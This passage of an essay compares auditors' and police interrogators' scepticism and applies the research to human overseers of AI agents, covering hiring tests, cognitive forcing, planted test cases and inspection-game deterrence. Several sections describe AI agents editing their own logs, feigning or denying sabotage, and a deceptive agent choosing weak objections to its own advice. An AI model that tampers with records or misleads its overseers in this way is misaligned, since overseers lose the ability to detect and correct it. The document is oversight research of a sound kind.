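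Supporters of presumptive doubt can point to audits that failed. According to Quadackers, a 2001 analysis of fraud cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission found too little scepticism in 60% of them and too little evidence-gathering in 80%. But the analysis covered only fraud cases, so it cannot show how many honest companies a more suspicious auditor would have wrongly challenged. Knowing that an audit missed a fraud may also make it easy to conclude that the auditor was too trusting.

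*Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) notes that some researchers treat scepticism as a personality trait. The best-known questionnaire for it is Hurtt's Professional Skepticism Scale (2010), in which people rate their agreement with 30 statements. One is "I often accept other peoples' explanations without further thought", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score.

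The scale covers six traits. Three concern how people examine evidence: a questioning mind, a tendency to suspend judgement and a desire for knowledge. The fourth is an interest in the motives and integrity of whoever supplies the evidence. The last two, self-confidence and self-determination, are included because an auditor who notices a problem must also be willing to act on it. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, by Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, reports that some international firms tell staff their scores and urge low scorers to be more sceptical.

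### What the fraud standard requires

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has rewritten its fraud standard as *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Some commenters on the draft wanted it to include a "suspicious mindset". According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board refused because it wanted to keep an ordinary audit distinct from a forensic one.

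The board did change the standard in other ways to make auditors less trusting. It deleted a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms worried that the deletion would seem to expand their duties, while regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from its general auditing standard too. The board also removed references to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty, so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

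The standard builds suspicion mostly into procedures that auditors must follow whatever they think of the company's managers. In every audit, they must treat managers' ability to override controls as a fraud risk. They must presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, and work out where it lies. They must also test individual bookkeeping entries and investigate inconsistent answers.

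Auditors must also make some of their checks unpredictable, which makes it harder for a deceiver to prepare. The IAASB warns that procedures that work well for finding errors may not find fraud.

However, the standard is not entirely neutral. It forbids auditors from designing tests that favour evidence supporting managers' claims or leave out evidence against them, but it has no matching rule against favouring evidence of fraud.

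### Sceptical judgements with no right answer

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, tested whether neutral scepticism or presumptive doubt better predicts auditors' judgements. Their participants were 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a large firm in the Netherlands. They measured neutral scepticism with Hurtt's scale and presumptive doubt with a general questionnaire about trust in other people, counting low trust as high doubt.

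The article appears to use part of the data from Quadackers's earlier thesis, which describes the task. Auditors read about a company whose gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold, had risen unexpectedly. The chief financial officer attributed the rise to a change in the mix of products sold. In one version of the case, managers were cautious and received mostly fixed salaries. In the other, they were aggressive, applied controls less strictly and depended on bonuses tied to profit.

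The auditors estimated how likely it was that the officer's explanation accounted for the rise, and how likely fraud was. They also listed other possible explanations and proposed how many hours the audit should take, knowing that the previous one had taken 100.

Auditors' low trust predicted sceptical judgements better than their scores on Hurtt's scale did, particularly when the company's controls were weak. Auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher, so Quadackers and colleagues concluded that the findings support presumptive doubt.

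The thesis gives more detailed results for a larger group, including 291 auditors from three firms who completed the trust questionnaire. When controls were weak, auditors whose trust was one standard deviation below average put the likelihood of fraud about 8.5 percentage points higher than the average auditor did. When controls were strong, the difference was about 3 points. Weak controls raised the average estimate by about 23 points, so the facts of the case mattered more than the auditor's disposition.

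These results don't show that suspicious auditors were more accurate, because, as Quadackers acknowledges, the case had no correct answer. When controls were weak, the average auditor put the likelihood of fraud at about 43%. Auditors one standard deviation less trusting than average put it at about 52%, and those one standard deviation more trusting put it at about 35%. The trusting auditors' estimates would be the most accurate of the three if one in five such companies were fraudulent, and the suspicious auditors' would be if three in five were. It is also unsurprising that people who expect others to be dishonest suspect more fraud, since the two questions measure similar attitudes.

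When controls were strong, less trusting auditors thought of fewer ways the accounts could be wrong. Quadackers suggests that they concentrated on fewer possibilities and gave each more weight. That would help if they picked the right ones, but the case can't show whether they did.

Partners were more trusting than junior auditors but made the most sceptical judgements. Quadackers thinks they had learned to compensate for their trust. If so, people with a trusting disposition can be trained to make sceptical professional judgements. But among those who completed the trust questionnaire, all the most junior staff came from one firm and none of the partners did, so differences between firms could also explain the result.

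### When researchers plant the errors

A better test is to hide known problems in an auditor's material and count how many the auditor finds. Quadackers describes a 2008 study by Hurtt and others in which auditors who scored high on Hurtt's scepticism scale found more contradictions in audit files but fewer mechanical errors. This suggests a sceptical disposition may direct attention towards some problems and away from others. But we can't tell whether either group had a higher d′ without knowing how many sound items each questioned.

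*Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a review from the International Federation of Accountants, describes a study by Brazel and others that better supports suspicion. Auditors in the study generally failed to react to a warning sign of fraud, and a prompt to help them identify it worked only when the initial assessment of fraud risk was high. Expecting fraud may therefore help people use a clue they would otherwise dismiss. But that expectation came from an assessment of the particular audit, not from a general belief that people are dishonest.

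Instructions can have a similar effect. In another study in the review, audit managers identified fraud risks more effectively and efficiently, and chose more relevant tests, when a partner strongly emphasised scepticism. When risk rose, auditors who scored low on scepticism increased their sceptical behaviour more than high scorers did, so a risky situation may make up for some of the difference in disposition.

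Evidence from real audits is harder to interpret. *Does Professional Skepticism Affect Audit Quality?* compares Belgian auditors' scores on both questionnaires with their reports on financially distressed companies. More sceptical auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. The questionnaires therefore predict decisions at work, but the extra warnings could reflect either better judgement or a lower threshold for issuing them. Auditors with better judgement would issue more warnings about companies that later failed without also issuing more about those that survived.

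### Paying for doubts that find nothing

Even an auditor with good judgement may hesitate to investigate if doubts that prove unfounded harm their career. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* summarises a 2016 study by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart of how supervisors rate junior auditors. The junior auditor's sceptical behaviour was the same in every case; only the outcome differed. Supervisors gave lower ratings when an appropriate investigation found no misstatement.

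*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* found the same pattern. It suggests this may be partly because extra testing usually takes an audit over budget. The overrun is a real cost, but the junior auditor could not have known beforehand that the investigation would find nothing.

Suppose an auditor loses one point in a performance review for raising an unfounded doubt and gains ten for finding a misstatement. Investigating is then worthwhile for the auditor only if the chance of a misstatement is above about 9%. If the firm considers a missed misstatement 100 times as bad as a wasted investigation, it should want auditors to investigate whenever the chance is above about 1%. Even a suspicious auditor therefore has a reason to stay quiet when the chance is between about 1% and 9%.

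Overseers of AI systems would face a more severe form of this problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the suspicious overseer caught about 7 harmful actions and raised 1,585 false alarms. A manager who penalized the overseer for each false alarm would soon teach them to stop flagging actions.

Rewarding people for reasonable doubts that prove unfounded can also backfire. In three experiments, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that auditors who received such a reward could become less sceptical in later tasks that contained warning signs (*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, 2021). The auditors saw the reward as a lucky result and avoided risking it. When a supervisor gave these rewards consistently, however, auditors became more willing to act on their doubts.

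Presumptive doubt may also make it harder to keep staff. In a survey included in the IFAC review, audit professionals with more presumptive doubt felt less suited to the job and trusted their organisation less, which was associated with a stronger intention to leave. Those with more neutral scepticism tended to feel better suited to the job and less inclined to leave. The survey can't show whether presumptive doubt causes auditors' unhappiness or results from it.

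### Investigators who see more liars

Research on police investigators more clearly separates detecting lies better from accusing more people. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe a 1999 experiment in which people committed one of four mock crimes and then denied it in an interview. Other participants watched the recordings and judged who was lying. Some of these observers had first been trained in the Reid technique, an interrogation method that teaches investigators to read signs of deception. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones.

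Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used similar recordings to compare experienced investigators with trained and untrained students. In their signal detection analysis, neither training nor experience affected the ability to tell lies from truths, but both seemed to make people readier to judge a suspect deceptive, which Meissner and Kassin call investigator bias. According to Kassin and colleagues, the experienced detectives were also more confident than the students.

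The comparison cannot show that police work caused the bias, since suspicious people may be more likely to join the police or stay in it. Mock crimes also carry little risk for the suspect, so real suspects might behave differently. But these studies used statements known to be true or false, measured judgments of each separately, and found no sign that professional suspicion improved detection.

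Being quick to suspect lies could still be sensible in a real police station if most suspects there are guilty. But police would need a reliable way to know that, and counting confessions is not reliable if interrogators can get innocent people to confess. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review research on interrogation tactics that can lead to false confessions and wrongful convictions.

### How a presumption of guilt confirms itself

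Interrogation normally follows a more neutral interview, in which police decide whether the suspect is probably guilty. Kassin explains that they sometimes base this decision on witnesses or other independent evidence, but sometimes on a hunch from the suspect's behavior. When Kassin raises the risk of false confessions, interrogators usually answer, "I do not interrogate innocent people". An interrogator who believes this has little reason to treat a denial as evidence of innocence.

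In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky tested the effect of such a belief. They had 52 interrogators question 52 suspects, some guilty of a mock theft and some innocent. The researchers led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others to expect that most were innocent.

Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and more often judged the suspect guilty. They also pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. One likely reason is that innocent suspects keep denying the crime, and an interrogator who is sure they are guilty takes the denials as resistance.

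Neutral observers who then listened to the interviews tended to rate suspects as guilty when the interrogators had presumed them guilty. The observers failed to allow for how much the questioning had shaped the suspects' behaviour. A second opinion is therefore a weak safeguard if it relies on a record that the first person's suspicion has distorted.

Pressure can produce more confessions while making each one weaker evidence. Suppose half of 100 suspects are guilty, and mild questioning gets confessions from 40% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. On average, that gives 20 true confessions and 0.5 false ones, so about 98% are true. If harder questioning raises the rates to 60% and 10%, there will be 30 true confessions and 5 false ones, and only about 86% will be true. An interrogator who counts confessions would think the harder method had worked much better.

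### Which profession an overseer resembles

The most important difference between the two professions is that an interrogator's suspicion can change the evidence. An interrogator relies heavily on a suspect's answers and demeanour, which can change under pressure. An auditor can check a company's claims against bank statements, contracts and customers' records, which stay the same however suspicious the auditor is.

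Someone who reviews an AI agent's logs, or a developer who runs its code and compares the results with what it reported, is in much the same position as an auditor. But this holds only if the agent can't alter the records. The IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees because managers can often manipulate accounting records and override controls. An agent that can edit its own logs has similar power, so its overseer needs a separate record.

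An overseer who asks an agent to explain a suspicious action, and judges the agent by its answer, is closer to an interrogator than to an auditor. A leading question could well influence the answer, since some models tend to agree with their users. The agent might apologise for sabotage that never happened, or give a fluent denial that is just as uninformative. Anyone who later reads the conversation could make the same mistake as the observers in the interrogation experiment.

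An approver who reads an agent's command and checks which files it affects is doing a small audit, while one who relies on the agent's stated reason is doing something more like judging a suspect's story. Human raters face a similar choice between checking an answer's claims and judging how convincing it sounds. A person who investigates alerts from an automated monitor can usually consult records, but the monitor has already marked the case as suspicious. If they presume guilt, they may read harmless oddities as confirmation, even though nearly all of the alerts may be false.

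Overseers of AI systems may have the same kind of evidence as auditors but less incentive to question it. Auditors who miss a fraud can be sued and can damage their reputations, which offsets some of the pressure from clients and budgets to stop asking questions. A developer who approves an agent's work is under similar pressure to finish, but often faces no comparable consequences for missing a problem.

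## Choosing, training and organising overseers

No personality questionnaire predicts detection well enough to use in hiring. People's trust in others does not predict how well they spot lies, and their trust in machines mainly predicts their first impressions of a machine. Across more than 100 studies of lie detection, a person's age, education, experience and confidence also had no significant relationship with accuracy, and police officers and psychologists did no better than students.

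### Thoughtfulness and expertise

Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, looks more promising. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people high in this trait accepted less of an AI system's wrong advice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that they also make better decisions with AI help.

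The details are less encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. When the suggestion simply appeared with an explanation, the half of participants with the higher need for cognition followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 50% for the other half.

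However, the groups' overall accuracy implies that the first half rejected about 15% of the correct suggestions, while the second rejected about 43%. If rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, d′ was about 0.3 for the more thoughtful half and 0.2 for the rest. The second group caught more errors because they rejected more suggestions, both correct and wrong. People with a higher need for cognition may therefore detect errors slightly better, but these are rough estimates and the difference is too small to use in hiring.

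Expertise should matter more, because experts can check the work against what they know, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study were right 74% of the time without help, but when they trusted the assistant, they accepted about a quarter of its wrong diagnoses. Employers should require overseers to have enough expertise to recognise a bad action, but shouldn't assume that experts will look for one.

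### Testing candidates on the work

A better way to choose overseers is to give candidates a sample of the job. The employer prepares a mix of cases it knows to be good or bad, and lets candidates open the files and run the checks they would have at work. It then counts each candidate's hits and false alarms separately and uses them to calculate d′ and c, because a single score for accuracy, or for errors caught, would not distinguish candidates who judge well from those who are quick to flag a case as bad.

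The test should also record how confident candidates are in each decision. Appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis use the term, requires a person to notice bad advice and act on it, and someone can notice it without acting. A candidate who rates a bad command as suspicious but approves it anyway needs a different remedy from one who saw nothing wrong. Confidence ratings also let the employer compare candidates at several confidence thresholds.

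Such a test needs many cases. Suppose one candidate has a true d′ of 2.0 and another 1.5. With 10 good and 10 bad cases each, the better candidate would get the higher score only about 71% of the time. With 50 of each, that rises to about 89%, and with 200 of each, to about 99%.

The test is also useless if candidates hardly differ in ability. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that the lie detection tests Law and colleagues discuss would have to be roughly 8 to 16 times as long to be acceptably reliable. People may differ more when they can investigate, but nobody should assume so. An employer can check whether candidates who do well on the odd-numbered cases also do well on the even-numbered ones.

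If they do, the gain over a questionnaire could be large. Hiring the top tenth of scorers on a questionnaire that correlates at 0.2 with skill would bring in people about 0.35 standard deviations more skilled than average, compared with 1.4 for a test that correlates at 0.8.

A candidate's c (their bias towards flagging or accepting cases) should count for less than their d′ (their ability to tell good cases from bad), since an employer can change c by explaining how bad each kind of mistake is. It would be more useful to run the test twice, once where mistakes do little harm and once where misses do serious harm, and see whether candidates change their threshold for flagging. Someone who flags the same cases both times has a fixed habit of trust or suspicion, which is a drawback in a job where the stakes vary.

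A hiring test can't measure how well someone stays attentive over months of routine work. Candidates know that bad cases are coming, and when half the cases are bad, they stay more alert than they will on the job.

### Warnings and Article 14

A warning is the cheapest form of training, and the EU AI Act comes close to requiring one. Under Article 14, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

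As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. When the duty binds employers therefore depends on the amended timetable. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary programming agent would usually fall outside it.

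Awareness alone seems unlikely to achieve much. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given sound advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in 2025 with doctors from several institutions in Pakistan.

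The doctors in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Asking overseers whether they are aware of automation bias would tell an employer little about whether they meet the aim of Article 14. A proper test would count how many known errors they accept and how much correct advice they reject.

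Teaching people the signs of deception has also had disappointing results. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which features of a statement, such as contradictions or unprompted corrections, distinguish lies from truths. On average, participants were right about fewer than six of the 17 features. Those who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (r = 0.14), but were no better at identifying lies.

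That study measured what people already believed and did not train anyone. But *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, suggests that training might not help much either, because the signs of lying are weak. It concludes that making liars and honest people behave more differently would improve detection more than teaching the signs would. For an overseer of AI, the equivalent would be to improve the records, for example by requiring an agent to attach the output of every test it reports.

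### Practice with failures

Overseers may check a system's advice more thoroughly if they have seen it fail during training than if they have only been told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the information behind its advice, though still not all of it. People who later accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

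This is encouraging because the training changed how much people investigated, which can raise d′, whereas a suspicious attitude alone mostly changes how much evidence they demand. But 24 people are too few to show that training reliably prevents wrong acceptances, and the experiment was not designed to show whether people also rejected more correct advice. It also dates from a time when aids had few possible faults. The next version of an AI agent may no longer make the errors that a trainer chose for the training.

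Training against misinformation has been studied in much larger samples. In psychological inoculation, people are exposed to weakened examples of manipulation, often in a game or a short video, so that they recognise the technique later. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from manipulative content.

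Other reanalyses have found that such games mainly made people more likely to call any item false, without making them better at telling true items from false ones. The disagreement may come from which experiments and news items researchers include. Even if the games do help, recognising an emotive headline is quite different from finding a fault in unfamiliar code. An employer who trains overseers with examples of bad actions should also include good actions that look alarming, and score overseers on both.

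### Making people think first

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions of forcing in the meal experiment. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, others waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Across the three versions, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed fell from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

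Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient hardly changed, from 56% to 57%. This implies that people followed slightly fewer correct suggestions, about 67% instead of 72%. On these estimates d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing seems to have helped people tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, not just made them reject more. Among participants high in need for cognition, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, and among the others from about 0.2 to 0.3.

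The small loss of correct acceptances may be due to chance, but if it is real, it could matter a great deal when errors are rare. In the experiment, one suggestion in four was wrong. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, forcing deliberation would cause roughly 300 extra rejections of good suggestions for every extra bad one stopped. An employer would do better to force deliberation only for actions that could do serious harm.

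*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* reports mixed results for a related method, partial explanations, which give people some of the reasoning and leave them to work out the rest.

People also dislike being forced. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants resisted wrong advice best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Overseers may switch off a check that annoys them if they can, as many users of Claude Code already have.

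### Responding to the overseer's trust

Designers could limit interventions to times when an overseer's trust is very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with science questions and medical diagnoses, asking participants to rate their trust after each problem. The assistant added reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8 out of 10, and an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5.

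Counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. To check that participants had not just become more dismissive, Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice accepted to the share of correct advice rejected. Rejecting more of everything would lower the first figure but raise the second. The total fell by 19% to 36%, so participants had improved on both measures.

When trust was low, supporting explanations also helped, cutting the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, and the total fell there too. When participants worked with a real language model instead of the simulated assistant, the combined method reduced wrong acceptances at high trust from 56% to 42% and wrong rejections at low trust from 65% to 44%.

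Counter-explanations helped less when the assistant showed them with every answer. When the assistant was overconfident, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who saw none. A permanent warning about automation bias could easily fail in the same way.

Making people wait ten seconds before accepting advice also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. Telling them that the AI was "thinking" did not help when their trust was low. A ten-second wait matters little for an occasional decision, but it would add up to nearly 17 minutes over 100 approvals a day.

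These are the best results of any of the interventions, because participants accepted less wrong advice without accepting less correct advice. But the method needs people to learn the correct answer after every problem and report their trust each time, and overseers rarely do either. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how the interaction had gone instead, none of their methods reliably detected when trust was very high or very low.

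The assistant in these experiments also gave honest arguments against its own advice. A deceptive agent could choose weak objections instead, and knowing how much its overseer trusted it would help it choose them. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that designers could misuse a model of the user's trust to manipulate people. A separate reviewer would be a safer source of counterarguments.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

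Employers can also improve oversight without changing anyone's judgement, by sending overseers fewer prompts. Suppose 100 prompts arrive each day, and an overseer has time to read 15 of them and recognises 90% of the dangerous commands they read. If they choose the 15 at random, they will stop 13.5% of the dangerous commands. If the employer instead sends only the ten riskiest prompts, and those contain 80% of the dangerous commands, the overseer can read all ten and stop 72%.

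This works only if someone can identify the risky prompts in advance and the overseer actually reads the ones that remain. The second assumption is plausible but not certain, given how often Claude Code users reject plans.

An automated reviewer can do the sorting. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into allowed and blocked, checks each action before it runs. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto about 10% of sessions included a block, so most sessions don't interrupt the user.

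Automated screening can make human review more efficient. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. If the automated reviewer flags 89% of the harmful actions and 1% of the good ones, a person sees about 109 actions, and about one in 12 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. Spending two minutes on each would take under four hours, whereas spending 20 seconds on each of the original 10,000 would take almost 56. If the person refuses 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the good ones among the flagged actions, they will stop eight harmful actions and only five good ones.

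The weakness of automatic sorting is that no person will see a harmful action if the reviewer passes it. Inspecting a random sample of passed actions is good practice, but a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including the harmful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is a sensible exception.

Several overseers can do better than one on decisions that remain difficult. If three people each have a d′ of 1.5 and make unrelated errors, averaging their scores gives a d′ of about 2.6. They will probably share some errors, since they read the same log. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging gives a d′ of about 1.8. UK AISI wants researchers to test several methods for training AI models, including pooling raters' judgements and weighting them by the raters' confidence. It also asks whether raters know how long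 to spend on each case, since they should decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly.

Rotation can help overseers stay attentive. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. Overseers could work similar shifts, but each one taking over would have to learn what the agent has been doing. Breaks may also do little for overseers who have stopped reading prompts because nearly all are harmless, since they will still remember that when they return.

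### Planted test cases

Airports have a more direct way to keep screeners looking. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This system, called threat image projection, gives managers a record of each screener's hits and gives screeners feedback they would almost never get from real bombs.

An employer could do the same by occasionally showing an overseer a dangerous command that cannot run. The study with 1,053 testers did this once per person. Such tests would measure attention in ordinary work, which a hiring test can't do. But estimating one overseer's hit rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 tests, or 5,000 prompts if one prompt in 50 is a test.

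Planted cases also make targets less rare, which should reduce misses. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searches with many targets and full feedback helped people catch more rare targets later. The gain came from people becoming more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose too.

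That side effect could be large. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5, thinks one action in 1,000 is harmful, and considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. They should flag about 1% of good actions. If tests lead them to expect one bad action in every 50, their best threshold falls and they should flag about 39%. People adjust less than the formula implies, and an employer may want somewhat more flags. But planting tests too often will cause far too many false alarms.

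It also matters how plausible the planted cases are. Axon, a police technology company, sells an AI tool that drafts police reports and can insert nonsense into a draft to make officers read it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, calls the company's safeguards "of dubious utility" and says police often do not use them. Inserted nonsense can show whether an officer has read the draft, but not whether they would notice a plausible sentence describing something that never happened.

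Planting test cases in overseers' work is probably the best available way to keep them attentive, provided that employers also score how overseers treat actions known to be good. Employers who penalise only missed problems will teach overseers to flag everything.

### When checking deters

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of bad actions. Checks may also prevent some, if whoever might commit them expects to be caught. An inspection game shows how much checking this takes.

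Suppose a violator gains g from a bad action that goes unnoticed and loses P if caught, and gets nothing by behaving well. An inspector checks a share q of all actions, and each check of a bad action succeeds with probability d. (This d is a hit rate, not d′.) The violator is caught with probability qd, so the expected gain from a violation is

(1 − qd)g − qdP

Violating stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero, which happens when

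q = g ÷ [d(g + P)]

With g = 1 and P = 4, perfect checks deter the violator if they cover 20% of actions. Less reliable checks have to cover more.

| Chance that a check succeeds (d) | Share of actions to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100% |
| Below 0.2 | No rate is enough |

The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is below that limit, even though they saw a prompt for every one. At that rate, checking would not deter anyone unless the penalty were more than six times the gain.

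The inspector also chooses whether to check. Suppose a check costs 1, a successful violation costs the employer 100, and d is 0.5. Checking a bad action saves 50 on average, so checks are worthwhile only if more than 2% of actions are bad. An inspector who decides case by case will stop checking once violations fall below that level, and the violator can then start again. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, 2% of actions are violations and the inspector checks 40% of all actions. A harsher penalty reduces how often the inspector checks, but the violation rate stays at 2%.

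An inspector who commits to checking slightly more than 40%, whatever the recent record, does better, because violating is never worthwhile. This is a strong argument for fixing the rate of checks by rule. Overseers who relax after a quiet month are responding reasonably to the evidence, but an opponent who notices will start violating again.

The game applies well to people, including overseers. An overseer who skims a prompt saves perhaps 20 seconds. If one prompt in 50 is a planted test and a skimmer always misses it, skimming saves no time overall once each missed test takes up about 17 minutes of the overseer's time. A short compulsory retraining session after each missed test would be enough.

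It is much less clear that an AI system would respond this way. The model applies to someone who chooses to violate, has some idea of how often checks occur, and wants to avoid the penalty. Plain errors do not meet the first condition, since nobody can deter an agent from a mistake it does not know it is making. An AI agent also has no salary or reputation of its own to lose. The nearest equivalent to P is that developers might retrain or withdraw the system, and whether the system acts to avoid this depends on tendencies it acquired in training, which its developers may not know about.

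Retraining can make bad behaviour rarer even if the model never anticipates being retrained. But this corrects behaviour after the fact rather than deterring it, and it works only on behaviour that somebody has caught. Because copies of a model share weights, one discovery can also lead developers to change every copy. That would make P very large for a model that cared about its copies and irrelevant for one that did not.

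An employer should therefore not rely on deterrence when deciding how many of an agent's actions to check. If a check detects a bad action half the time (d = 0.5), checking 40% of actions would stop the human violator in the example. If an agent ignores the checks, the same rate of checking would catch only one bad action in five.
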